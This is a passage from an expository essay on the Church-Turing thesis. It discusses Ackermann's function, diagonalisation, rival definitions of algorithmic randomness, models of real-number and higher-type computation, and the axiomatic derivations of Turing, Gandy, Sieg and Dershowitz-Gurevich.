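The primitive recursive functions show how a natural definition of computability can leave something out. They include addition, multiplication, powers, factorials and almost every other function that comes up in ordinary arithmetic. Thoralf Skolem introduced them in 1923, and anyone who tested the definition against familiar examples would have found that it worked until 1928, when Ackermann published a computable function that is not primitive recursive. Dershowitz and Gurevich use this case to warn that a counterexample can take time to appear. They add that Newton's mechanics lasted much longer than the Church-Turing thesis has before physicists found it inadequate.

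In a simplified form that logicians now use, three equations define Ackermann's function:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Anyone can calculate with these. For example, A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, A(0, 1)) = A(0, 2) = 3. The calculation always ends, because each value depends only on values with a smaller first number, or with the same first number and a smaller second one.

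The function grows extremely fast as m increases. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. For every primitive recursive function f, there is a fixed m such that f(n) is less than A(m, n) for every n. If A(n, n) were primitive recursive, then for some m it would be less than A(m, n) for every n. Setting n equal to m would make A(m, m) less than itself, which is impossible, so A(n, n) is not primitive recursive.

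A convergence argument would not have revealed the gap. *Confluence and Classification* (Chen, 2024) describes a 1935 result by the mathematician Rózsa Péter. She added two apparently stronger kinds of recursion to the primitive recursive functions, including one in which a value can depend on all earlier values and not just the previous one. Neither addition produced any new functions. Péter also found that a simpler kind of recursion was enough to produce all the primitive recursive functions.

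Kleene would have given less weight to agreement among variants of a single idea, and these could be seen as such variants. But the same class also has less closely related descriptions. For example, the primitive recursive functions are exactly those computed by programs in a simple language where the number of times a loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins. So different approaches can agree on a class that is too narrow, and it is fair to ask what makes Turing's class any better.

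### Why diagonalisation does not produce a counterexample

The best answer comes from the failure of Kleene's diagonal argument against Church's proposal. A diagonal argument does work against the primitive recursive functions. It also works against any other list f₁, f₂, f₃, … of total functions (functions with a value for every input) if a rule produces the list with instructions for calculating each function.

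1. Define a new function d by d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.
2. A person can calculate d(n) by finding the nth set of instructions, applying it to n and adding 1. This always gives an answer because fₙ is total.
3. Suppose that d were on the list, say as f₇. Then d(7) would be f₇(7).
4. By definition, d(7) is f₇(7) + 1. No number equals itself plus 1, so d is not f₇, and the same reasoning applies to every other place on the list.

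A rule can list the primitive recursive functions by writing out their definitions in order of length, so this argument yields a calculable function outside the class even without Ackermann's example. Adding the new function to the list doesn't help, because the argument also applies to the longer list. If a definition guarantees an answer for every input and a rule can list its instances, it leaves out some calculable total functions.

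Turing machines have no such guarantee, because some never stop. The functions they compute, which logicians call the partial recursive functions, may lack a value for some inputs. A rule can list all of these functions by listing the machine tables. φₙ denotes the function that the nth machine computes.

1. Define d(n) as φₙ(n) + 1 if φₙ(n) has a value, and leave d(n) without a value otherwise.
2. A machine can compute d. It imitates the nth machine on input n and adds 1 if that machine stops.
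3. So d is on the list, say as φ₇.
4. If φ₇(7) had a value, it would equal itself plus 1. Therefore it has no value, and the seventh machine runs forever on input 7.

There is no contradiction this time, because d is simply one of the functions on the list.

Two ways of repairing the argument fail because each requires something no Turing machine can do. The first is to fill the gaps by letting g(n) be φₙ(n) + 1 where that has a value, and 0 where it does not. This function is total and is not on the list, but calculating g(n) requires knowing whether the nth machine ever stops on input n, and no Turing machine can determine this in every case. The second is to keep only the machines that give a value for every input and apply the original argument to them. No machine can produce this shorter list, because if one could, the argument would yield a total function that a machine computes but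 that is missing from a complete list of such functions.

Kleene was persuaded because diagonalization, the method he trusted to refute any proposed definition of computability, had failed for a reason he could understand. In 1952 he made the more general claim that every method that might have led outside the defined class of functions had either stayed inside it or produced a function with no effective process of calculation. In 1946 Gödel had called it "a kind of miracle" that the diagonal procedure doesn't lead outside the class.

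It also answers part of Kreisel's question. The primitive recursive functions illustrate the error of admitting only procedures whose form guarantees an answer, and Turing's definition cannot rest on that error. Giving the machines more tapes or symbols doesn't let them compute anything new, and in 1956 Karel de Leeuw and colleagues showed that coin flips don't either. If a machine that flips coins has a chance above zero of producing a particular infinite sequence of digits, an ordinary machine can produce that sequence too.

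Still, surviving the diagonal argument does not prove that a class is the right one. Turing machines that could also look up whether any given ordinary machine stops would compute more functions than ordinary machines, and the diagonal argument would fail against them for the same reason. If people had some undiscovered rule for answering that question, Turing's class would be too narrow and would still survive the argument. Nobody has found such a rule, and this is again inductive evidence for the thesis.

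### What the agreement does not show about machines

Some writers have drawn a much larger conclusion from the equivalence of the definitions. In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell described the definitions as a "large zoo" of formulations of the maximal classes of machines, and took their agreement to show that there is a most general kind of machine. Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, calls this inference the "equivalence fallacy". Turing, Church and Post were defining what a person can calculate by rule, so the agreement of their definitions is evidence about human calculation and leaves open what physical devices can do.

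Copeland illustrates the difference with an imaginary machine. Its first step takes one minute and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps within two minutes. To determine whether a given Turing machine ever stops, it writes 0 on a reserved square and starts to simulate that machine. If the simulation stops, it changes the 0 to 1. After two minutes the square holds the correct answer, which no Turing machine can give in every case.

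This doesn't refute the Church-Turing thesis, because an effective method has to finish in finitely many steps. It also doesn't show that anyone could build such a device, which depends on physics. The definitions from the 1930s would agree with one another whether or not physics allowed it, so by the calculation above, their agreement is not evidence either way. Gandy called the separate claim about machines Thesis M and pointed out that it fails for some machines that obey Newton's laws, if their parts can be arbitrarily long and signals can travel arbitrarily fast.

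### What mathematicians use agreement for

Mathematicians frequently mention the Church-Turing thesis and the equivalence of the definitions. Chen surveys what they write and finds that they often do so for a more practical purpose, which doesn't depend on whether Turing captured the informal concept. Frequent mentions alone therefore don't show that mathematicians have weighed the evidence and found it sufficient.

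One use of agreement between formalisms is to guess further equivalences. Post's prediction is an early example. Much later, Stephen Wolfram conjectured that certain cellular automata could carry out any computation, and one of them, Rule 110, turned out to do so. Cellular automata are rows or grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Such guesses require only noticing that similar earlier formalisms had proved equivalent.

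People also use Church's thesis to justify informal proofs. A textbook author describes a procedure in ordinary words and adds that "by Church's thesis" a Turing machine can carry it out. The reader is relying on long experience of turning such descriptions into formal ones, not on a philosophical claim. Chen's most convincing evidence comes from a branch of logic that extends computability to infinite ordinals. The logician Noam Greenberg invokes "some kind of Church-Turing thesis" there, even though people had no everyday concept of infinite calculation for the definitions to capture.

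Chen separately discusses using agreement to show that a result does not depend on how one codes the objects. An example of what can go wrong is Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani's 1993 definition of a quantum Turing machine, which placed no limits on the numbers governing the machine's transitions. Leonard Adleman and colleagues then proved that such machines could decide sets that no ordinary machine can, because the digits of those numbers could encode the answers. Bernstein and Vazirani's 1997 version allows only numbers that a machine can compute efficiently, and its quantum machines compute the same functions as ordinary ones.

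Chen leaves the question of whether agreement is evidence that a formalisation is correct to a planned second part of the article. That part will also discuss agreement as a sign that a line of research is fruitful or that a definition is robust. In June 2026, Chen's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, listed only the first part.

Chen's 2024 dissertation compares the case for Turing's definition with the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin collected thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. They drew on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases and radioactivity, and they gave nearly the same value. But different methods of finding atomic weights had already agreed by about 1860, and that hadn't settled whether atoms exist. On the account Chen favours, Perrin's experiments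 on the motion of tiny suspended particles were decisive because they provided a new kind of evidence, not just another matching number. Chen gives Turing's analysis of a human calculator the same role, since it offers a reason *why* the definitions agree. The comparison is not exact, because each of Perrin's methods measured something in the world, whereas an equivalence proof only relates one definition to another. The convergence argument therefore depends more on Turing's analysis than Perrin's case did on any one experiment.

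## What follows when rival definitions only partly agree?

Turing's definition of computability has no serious rival for functions of whole numbers. For some related concepts, however, one group of definitions agrees on one class of things and another group agrees on a different class. These cases can be used to test how much agreement between definitions can establish.

Longley (2003), in *Notions of computability at higher types I*, says that agreement between definitions is "certainly good evidence" that the functions Turing machines compute form a natural and robust class. A class is robust if different approaches, or changes to the details of one approach, keep leading back to it. Longley considers it debatable whether agreement is also good evidence that these functions include everything people can calculate.

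### Three ways to define a random sequence

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The sequence 010101… doesn't look random, yet its probability is zero, like that of every other individual sequence. In the first half of the twentieth century, Richard von Mises, Jean Ville, Abraham Wald and Church all worked on what makes an individual sequence random. According to Franklin and Porter's *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020), nobody had a satisfactory definition until the 1960s.

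The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed one in 1966 that imitates statistical testing. A statistician rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair if the results belong to a set that a fair coin would rarely produce. A Martin-Löf test is a list of sets of infinite sequences U₁, U₂, U₃, … that meets two conditions:

1. A fair coin has a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ of producing a sequence in Uₙ.
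2. One algorithm lists, for every n, finite strings such that Uₙ contains exactly the sequences that begin with one of them.

A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ, and it is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test. For example, suppose every even-numbered digit of a sequence is 0. Let Uₙ be the set of sequences whose first n even-numbered digits are all 0. Uₙ has probability 1/2ⁿ, and the sequence belongs to every Uₙ, so it is not random.

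Another approach starts from compression. In 1965 Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a finite string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of 50,000 1s has a very short program, but the results of 50,000 coin tosses almost certainly don't. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 binary digits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of length n can be printed by a program more than 10 digits shorter than the string. Martin-Löf reports Kolmogorov's thesis that maximal complexity adequately formalises the intuitive notion of randomness.

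To extend this to infinite sequences, one can require that no program save more than a fixed number of digits on any initial segment. Martin-Löf found that no sequence meets this requirement if every program counts. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr solved the problem by allowing only a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. This prevents a program's length from carrying information beyond what its digits carry. The sequence with 0 in every second place fails here too, since a program little more than half as long as an initial segment can reproduce it.

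The remaining approach uses gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar and can stake any part of her money on the next digit at even odds. If d(σ) is her capital after the string σ, the game is fair when

d(σ) = (d(σ0) + d(σ1)) / 2.

Such a function d is called a martingale. A strategy succeeds on a sequence if the gambler's capital is unbounded. She can stake everything on 0 at every second toss of the sequence in the example and have 2ⁿ dollars after 2n tosses. A sequence is random in this sense if no strategy whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below succeeds on it.

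These three definitions pick out the same sequences. Levin and Schnorr independently proved that the Martin-Löf random sequences are the incompressible ones, and Schnorr proved that they are also the ones on which no gambler of this kind succeeds. Part of the second proof is simple. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one dollar has a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ of ever having more than 2ⁿ dollars. The sequences on which she does so can therefore serve as Uₙ, and any sequence on which her strategy succeeds fails the resulting test.

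So far this looks like the case for Turing machines. Typicality, incompressibility and unpredictability are different informal ideas, and their formalisations agree.

### Schnorr's objections

Schnorr thought the gamblers in this theorem were unrealistic. An algorithm that approximates a gambler's capital from below produces increasing lower bounds, but never shows how close they are to the true value. If we allow only strategies whose capital an algorithm can compute to any desired precision, we get a different definition: a sequence is *computably random* if no such strategy succeeds on it.

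Schnorr also objected that a gambler's winnings might grow without limit but so slowly that she could never detect it. He therefore proposed that a computable strategy succeeds only if the gambler's capital infinitely often exceeds some computable threshold that grows without limit. A sequence is *Schnorr random* if no strategy succeeds on it in this sense.

Each change leaves a sequence fewer ways to fail, so every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random. Neither statement holds in reverse. But as Nies (2012) explains in *Almost everywhere theorems*, almost every sequence is random in each of these senses, so the definitions disagree only about a set of sequences that has probability zero. No algorithm can print any of the disputed sequences, because a gambler could use the algorithm to predict every digit.

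Each of the two rivals also has equivalent definitions. Martin-Löf's tests define Schnorr randomness if the probability of Uₙ must be exactly 1/2ⁿ instead of at most 1/2ⁿ. Rute (2018), in *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory*, argues that Schnorr randomness is also the notion implicit in the work of L. E. J. Brouwer, Errett Bishop and others who rebuilt mathematics by constructive methods.

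Computable randomness has an equivalent definition in calculus. A function whose graph never goes down has a derivative at almost every point. If we read a sequence of 0s and 1s as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, the sequence is computably random exactly when every computable function of this kind has a derivative at that number. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies published this result in 2016. If we instead require a derivative there for every computable function that can go both up and down but whose total movement is finite, we get Martin-Löf randomness. So the connection to calculus doesn't favor either definition over the other.

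Tests, compression and betting also agree on classes other than Martin-Löf's. If all the algorithms involved can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given Turing machine stops, the result is a stricter definition of randomness. Stronger oracles produce stricter definitions still, without end. Steven Kautz showed that the three approaches agree at every level, and therefore on infinitely many different classes. A defender of Martin-Löf can reply that nobody has an oracle. This is a good reason to prefer his level, but it comes from what counts as a usable test, not from the agreement. It also gives no reason to prefer his definition to Schnorr's, which need no oracle either.

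### Porter's case against a thesis for randomness

Delahaye (1991), in *Le concept de suite aléatoire et la thèse de Church*, draws a parallel between Church's thesis and a "Martin-Löf thesis", and calls the links between randomness and complexity definitive arguments for Martin-Löf's definition. *Randomness* (2015) reports that people who work on the foundations of randomness consider the problem of formalising the intuitive notion solved.

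Christopher Porter disagrees. His *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness* (2012) presents advocates of such a thesis with a "Justificatory Challenge", under which they must describe the intuitive conception of randomness precisely enough to justify their own definition and exclude the others. This is hard. Schnorr's second objection, for instance, depends on whether a sequence is random if a gambler can win unlimited amounts on it without ever being able to tell, and the ordinary use of "random" doesn't settle that.

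Porter also defends a "No-Thesis Thesis", the claim that no definition both determines a definite collection of sequences and captures everything that mathematicians have found significant about randomness. It is less persuasive as a contrast with computability, because the second requirement is very strict. Turing's definition doesn't capture everything significant about calculation either, since it leaves out how long a calculation takes.

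Porter (2016), in *On analogues of the Church–Turing thesis in algorithmic randomness*, goes further and recommends that we stop judging definitions of randomness by whether they capture an intuitive conception. Porter proposes asking instead whether a definition captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality", which connects it to theorems that hold at almost every point, such as the one about derivatives. Several definitions can pass this test, each for different theorems.

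Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, accepts that a thesis about randomness has some evidence comparable to that for the Church-Turing thesis, but doubts that a consensus will form. Franklin considers three properties that a random sequence ought to have and finds that Martin-Löf random sequences don't necessarily have them to a greater degree than other kinds of random sequence do.

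One expectation is that a random sequence should be of little use for computing anything. The number Ω, which Gregory Chaitin introduced, defies it. Ω is the probability that a certain universal machine stops if coin tosses supply its program. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random, yet they solve the halting problem:

1. To find out which programs of at most n digits stop, run all programs side by side.
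2. Whenever a program of length k stops, add 1/2ᵏ to a running total.
3. Wait until the total reaches the number given by the first n digits of Ω.
4. Any program of at most n digits that is still running will never stop, since its contribution would push the total above Ω.

Some Martin-Löf random sequences can be used to solve the halting problem, though together they have probability zero. Franklin and Keng Meng Ng found a stricter notion, difference randomness, that excludes exactly these sequences. Someone who expects random sequences to be useless for computation has a reason to prefer it, and the agreement between the three definitions of Martin-Löf randomness is no reason for them to change their mind.

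### Two ways to compute with real numbers

A real number such as π has infinitely many digits, so nobody can write it out in full as the input to a calculation. Two well-known ways to deal with this differ on which functions are computable.

In the approximation model, a Turing machine computes a function f if, given fractions as close to x as necessary, it can produce fractions as close to f(x) as required. The exponential function eˣ is computable in this model because a machine can add enough terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … to reach any required precision. For x between 0 and 1, the terms up to x¹⁰/10! give an error below one ten-millionth.

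But no machine in this model can test whether x is exactly 0. Suppose that x is 0, every fraction supplied is 0, and the machine answers "yes" after reading 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 fractions are also acceptable approximations to some very small positive number, so the machine would give the same answer for that number, which would be wrong.

Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale published the other model in 1989. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine stores exact real numbers. In a single step it can add, subtract, multiply or divide two of them, or check whether one is zero or positive. The zero test is therefore trivial, but the machine cannot compute eˣ exactly:

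1. Each possible finite course of a calculation applies a fixed series of arithmetic operations to x, so its result is one polynomial in x divided by another.
2. The inputs that lead to a given course are those that satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. They make up finitely many separate points and intervals.
3. A program has only countably many finite courses. Countably many separate points cannot cover all the real numbers, so at least one course must handle a whole interval.
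4. On that interval, eˣ would have to equal one polynomial divided by another, and it doesn't do so on any interval.

The same argument applies to the square root. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can still approximate both functions as closely as one likes.

Blum-Shub-Smale machines compute the same functions as Turing machines when the inputs are whole numbers and the program's only constants are rational numbers. The definitions differ only when other real numbers are involved, so people who agreed completely about computability on the whole numbers could still disagree about how to extend it to the reals.

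Each model also has some support from related ones. Researchers in computational geometry were already using a machine much like Blum, Shub and Smale's in the 1970s. For the other model, Longley (2017), in *Robust computability notions for types arising in classical analysis*, finds that many of the functions in analysis that count as computable do so whichever of many underlying models one chooses. For example, Longley notes that 1/x is computable for every x except 0, but that under "any reasonable definition" no computable function extends it to all real numbers. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can compute such an extension by checking whether x is 0 and returning 0 if it is, so "reasonable" here already excludes that model.

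One can argue for excluding the Blum–Shub–Smale model if the question is what a person can calculate with pencil and paper, because a person can't multiply two infinite decimals in one step. But Blum, Shub and Smale wanted a theory for numerical analysis, where people often count arithmetic operations and ignore rounding, so exact operations are a useful idealisation there.

### Functions that take functions as inputs

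A functional is a function that takes other functions as inputs. One example takes f to f(0) + f(1). Integration is another, since it takes a function and returns a number. Functionals can also be inputs to other functionals, and logicians call them all "operations of higher type."

Longley lists choices that anyone defining computability for functionals has to make: whether to allow every function as an input or only computable ones, whether the person calculating receives an input function f as a program or as a black box that returns f(n) for any n, and whether two calculations may run side by side.

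An example due to Kleene shows why the choice of inputs matters. He constructed a tree, which is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial part of each of its strings. An algorithm can check whether a string is in the tree. Some infinite sequences have all their initial parts in the tree, but every computable sequence eventually leaves it. The functional that returns the first place where a sequence leaves the tree can be computed by checking longer and longer initial parts. This search ends for every computable sequence, but it never ends for some others. Whether this is a computable functional with a value for every input therefore depends on which inputs are allowed.

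The question of running calculations side by side leads to a sharper conflict. Take two operations:

- **Parallel-or** receives two calculations, either of which may run forever, and finishes as soon as one of them does. A person can carry it out by working on each in turn.
- **The dependence test** receives a procedure that takes one calculation as its input, and determines whether the procedure can finish without it. If procedures do only one thing at a time, a person can run the procedure and watch whether it asks for its input.

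Parallel-or and the dependence test each seem computable in their own setting, but no definition of computability can include both. For any Turing machine, there is a procedure that applies parallel-or to its input and a run of that machine. This procedure can finish without its input exactly when the machine stops, so a test that decides whether a procedure needs its input would solve the halting problem. By contrast, among functions of whole numbers, one calculable function never excludes another.

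The notions on both sides are robust. In *The sequentially realizable functionals*, Longley (2002) shows that several independent constructions lead to the same notion, which includes the dependence test. In a 2003 survey, Longley counts around six natural notions of computable functional, each with several characterisations, and rejects the idea of a "Church's thesis for higher types".

Some of the disagreement disappears for functionals that always give an answer. Longley (2007) reports in *On the ubiquity of certain total type structures* that a wide range of approaches leads to only a handful of classes of these functionals. Under mild conditions, it no longer matters whether calculations can run in parallel. But the choice of inputs still matters, because Kleene's tree separates the class that admits only computable inputs from the class that admits non-computable ones as well.

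### Why a robust definition can still be the wrong one

Agreement between definitions is not enough to establish that they correctly capture an informal concept, which is what the convergence argument infers from it. Several definitions agree on Martin-Löf randomness, and several others agree on computable randomness. These two classes differ, so they cannot both be the extension of a single concept. Definitions can agree with one another on any number of different classes without matching the informal concept.

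A calculation with invented numbers shows how rival groups weaken the argument. Suppose there are six robust notions, one of them is correct, and every attempt at a definition is equally likely to arrive at any of the six. Two independent attempts both arrive at the correct notion with probability 1/36, and they arrive at the same notion, correct or not, with probability 6/36. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 1/6, the same as for a single attempt. Agreement would raise this chance if people's grasp of the concept made them more likely to arrive at the correct notion than at any other.

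For functions on the whole numbers, people can test a definition of computability against their judgement of particular cases. They could see that Ackermann's function, which is not primitive recursive, is calculable. This was enough to rule out primitive recursion as the definition, although the class of primitive recursive functions is robust. Such judgements are hard to obtain for random sequences, because no algorithm can print the sequences on which the definitions disagree. For functionals of higher type, Longley finds no clear "pre-formal notion" to test definitions against.

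## Can the Church-Turing thesis be derived from an analysis of calculation?

Computability has a derivation argument as well as a convergence argument. Gödel had the idea for a derivation about a year before Turing's work, when he still rejected Church's definition. Church told Kleene in a letter that Gödel thought logicians might be able to state what everyone accepts about effective calculability as axioms and work from those. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing did something close to this by analysing what a person does when calculating.

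Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel. *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) quotes his view that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt". Church also conceded that Turing's machines make the link with effectiveness in the ordinary sense "evident immediately". But *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) notes that textbooks seldom include the analysis. The textbooks rely instead on the agreement between definitions and the lack of counterexamples, which are only inductive evidence, whereas Turing's argument is deductive.

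### What a person does when calculating

Turing asked what processes a person can carry out in computing a number. His answer, which he called argument I, places these restrictions on her:

1. She writes on paper divided into squares, with at most one symbol in each, and uses only finitely many kinds of symbol.
2. She can observe at most B squares at once, where B is some fixed number.
3. When she looks elsewhere, each new square lies within L squares of one she was just observing, where L is also fixed.
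4. In one simple operation she changes at most one symbol, and only on a square she is observing.
5. Only finitely many states of mind affect what she does.
6. Her state of mind and the symbols she observes determine her next operation and her next state of mind.

Turing gave reasons for the main restrictions. He argued that the number of symbols must be finite because, if infinitely many symbols were each small enough to fit in a square, some would differ by arbitrarily little and nobody could tell them apart. He measured the difference between two symbols by the work needed to move the ink of one so that it formed the other. The restriction hardly limits the person calculating, because she can write a sequence of symbols instead of a new one, as people do with the digits of a large number.

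She can observe only a limited amount at once. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so one has to compare them digit by digit.

The limit on how far she can look needs more defence, since a person might jump straight to a distant square that carries a special mark. Turing replied that if each mark is a single symbol, there can be only finitely many such squares, and these can count among the squares she observes. If the marks are long sequences of symbols, finding the right one is not a simple operation. A reader who needs Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper has to compare the number with others figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

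### From the clerk to the machine

Suppose a clerk uses 10 symbols, counting the blank as one, observes 3 neighbouring squares at a time and has 5 states of mind. The squares can show 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Each combination can occur with any of the 5 states of mind, so there are 5,000 situations, and each determines one action. A table with 5,000 rows can therefore list the clerk's action in every situation. One row might be for state 2 with 4, 7 and 1 in view, where the clerk changes the 7 to an 8 and goes into state 3.

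Turing first described a machine that follows such a table directly. It scans B squares at once and can move to squares up to L away. He then remarked that this machine does not differ very essentially from his ordinary machines and left the details to the reader. In the example, an ordinary machine that scans one square at a time can do the same work as follows:

1. It starts on the left-hand square in a state that corresponds to the clerk's state of mind. It needs 5 of these states.
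2. It reads the first symbol and moves right into a state that records this symbol as well. It needs 50 of these.
3. It reads the second symbol and moves right into a state that records both symbols. It needs 500 of these.
4. It reads the third symbol. Its state and this symbol now identify one row of the clerk's table, and it carries out the action in that row.

The 500 states and 10 possible third symbols give 5,000 cases, one for each row. The machine also needs extra states to reach the square it has to change. It moves L squares in L steps. If the observed squares are not next to each other, it can mark them and search for the marks.

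The particular numbers don't matter. With 50 symbols, 20 observed squares and 1,000 states of mind, the table would have almost 10³⁷ rows. Nobody could write it out, but it would be finite, so some Turing machine would follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a finite table can also describe the clerk's behaviour however remarkable her states of mind are, as long as only finitely many of them matter. Even if she chose by brilliant insight in each of the 5,000 situations, the table would list her choices.

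### Doubts about paper and states of mind

Turing replaced the clerk's sheet of paper with a tape because he thought that people could always avoid using the second dimension. Gandy complained that Turing argued this "much too briefly". In long multiplication, for example, a clerk often adds a digit to the one directly above it. If she copied the rows onto a tape one after another, the two digits would be a whole row apart, and a row can be longer than L. She might then have to move a long way along the tape to read two digits that she could see at one glance on the sheet.

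Replacing two-dimensional paper with a one-dimensional tape affects only the number of steps. A machine can store each symbol with its row and column numbers and search the tape for the position it needs. Dershowitz and Gurevich raise a more general doubt, which Turing's remarks about paper do not settle. People calculate with many kinds of data, and it is not certain that strings of symbols can represent every kind, or that operations on strings can imitate every operation on the data.

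In 1972 Gödel objected to the restriction on states of mind, writing that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", and that the number of its states might grow without limit. Turing had already given two replies to this kind of objection. The first, similar to his argument about symbols, is that if there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. The second is that she can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more on the tape.

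The other reply, which Turing called argument III, replaces states of mind with written notes that anyone can read. He imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets the work. Before leaving, she writes a note of instructions that enables her to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine the next stage of the calculation.

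In this reply, Turing no longer needs to limit the number of states of mind, but he still assumes, without proof, that one fixed axiom in Hilbert's logic expresses how each stage leads to the next. A mind that kept inventing new ways of working might not fit any such axiom.

But such a mind would not be following an effective method either. Kleene required that someone be able to describe the whole method in finitely many words before choosing a question to apply it to. Turing discussed an infinite sequence that no machine computes, whose nth digit is 1 if the nth machine prints digits forever and 0 otherwise. He allowed that people might still be able to find as many of its digits as they liked by thinking of an essentially new method whenever the old ones stopped working. That would not refute his thesis, because they would have no single rule for the whole sequence. Gödel's objection is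 therefore a reason to doubt that minds are machines, but not to doubt the Church-Turing thesis, which he accepted.

### Church's stumbling block

Church had offered a derivation of his own in 1936, which Gandy called the "step-by-step" argument. Church took a function F to be effectively calculable if some system of logic contains, for every number m, a proof of the equation that gives the value of F(m). A person could then calculate F(m) by applying the rules of the system until the equation appeared. Church required each rule to be an effectively calculable operation, since otherwise nobody could use the system. He concluded that every such function is recursive.

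To reach this conclusion, Church had to "interpret this to mean" that each rule is a recursive operation. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg calls this step the "stumbling block" in the argument. If people could apply a non-recursive rule without ingenuity, they might be able to use it to calculate a non-recursive function, which would be a counterexample to Church's thesis. Church's argument rules out this case only by assumption.

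Sieg also called Church's reasoning "semi-circular". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too harsh, because Church did not appeal to his thesis to support the step. Church gave examples of systems with recursive rules, but no good reason to think that all usable rules are recursive. Turing's argument I supplies such a reason. It breaks a calculation into operations so simple that a finite table can list them, and a Turing machine can carry out every operation in the table.

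### Axioms for calculation

Turing's restrictions are informal, and several logicians have tried to turn them into exact axioms. Gandy did so for machines in 1980. Turing had relied on human limits that some machines don't share, such as writing only one symbol at a time. In John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, all the cells of a grid change at the same moment, however large the grid is.

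Gandy's four axioms cover devices of this kind. They represent each state of a device as a finite set, whose members may themselves be finite sets, and so on. They limit how deeply these sets can be nested and require that each state can be assembled from small parts in only one way and that every change has a local cause. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies the axioms. His unproved premise is that every discrete, deterministic machine satisfies them. He supported this premise partly by appealing to the physical fact that signals travel at a finite speed.

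In 2008, Sieg formulated Turing's analysis of human calculation as four axioms. His premise is that these axioms hold for everything a person can calculate by following rules.

Dershowitz and Gurevich object that Gandy and Sieg tie their axioms to one way of representing states, as sets of sets. They propose four postulates that allow a state to be any mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them:

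1. *Sequential time.* An algorithm goes from state to state in separate steps, and each state has at most one successor.
2. *Abstract state.* Every state is a structure. All the states in a calculation have the same objects and the same finite list of names for operations. Replacing the objects with others that are related in the same way makes no difference to the algorithm.
3. *Bounded exploration.* There is a fixed, finite list of expressions that determines every step. If all the expressions on the list have the same values in two states, the algorithm makes the same changes in both.
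4. *Arithmetical state.* At the start, the algorithm has nothing except its input and basic operations, such as addition, multiplication and testing whether two numbers are equal.

Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both a and b is an example. As long as b is not 0, it replaces the pair a and b with b and the remainder from dividing a by b. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Each step depends on just six expressions: a, b, 0, a ÷ b, b × (a ÷ b) and a − b × (a ÷ b). Here ÷ ignores any remainder, so the last expression is the remainder.

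Bounded exploration excludes a method that checks in a single step whether any earlier value of a function equals the current one, because the number of earlier values has no fixed limit. The postulate about the arithmetical state excludes a method that starts with a list of which Turing machines halt.

The proof that algorithms of this kind compute only recursive functions has two parts. First, a finite program can imitate any algorithm that satisfies sequential time, abstract state and bounded exploration, for a reason similar to why Turing's clerk needs only a finite table. Since it doesn't matter which objects a state contains, a step can depend only on which expressions on the list have equal values. If the list has six expressions, for example, they can be equal or unequal to one another in only 203 ways, so the program needs instructions for at most 203 cases. Second, if the program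 starts with only basic arithmetic, a program in an ordinary programming language can carry out the same steps, so the function it computes is recursive.

Dershowitz and Gurevich also prove a version for algorithms that use other objects, such as strings or graphs, to calculate with numbers. Its initial operations may be of any kind, as long as some coding turns them into recursive functions of numbers. This brings back something like Church's stumbling block. If people could carry out some basic operation on graphs that was not recursive under any suitable coding, the postulate would exclude it without any proof that it was not effective.

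The paper calls its theorem "Church's Thesis", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church's thesis is about effective calculability, which the theorem does not mention. Deriving the thesis requires the further premise that every effective method for calculating with numbers satisfies the postulates.

Peter Shor, who discovered a fast quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, has questioned such a premise. Gurevich (2019), in *Unconstrained Church-Turing Thesis Cannot Possibly Be True*, quotes Shor's objection that the axioms still need justification and are "actually false in the real world", because they leave out computations that use chance or quantum effects. Shor thinks the thesis itself is probably true. Gurevich replies that the proof covers only algorithms in the 1930s sense, which proceed one limited step at a time.

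That is a good reply if the question is Hilbert's, since a clerk who follows an effective method leaves nothing to chance. But it means that the postulates describe only one of several concepts of an algorithm. Gurevich believes that the thesis is false for a broad enough concept. One of his examples is Google Translate, whose program keeps changing as it learns. No fixed Turing machine could predict how it will translate slang that does not exist yet.

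### Calculation as deduction

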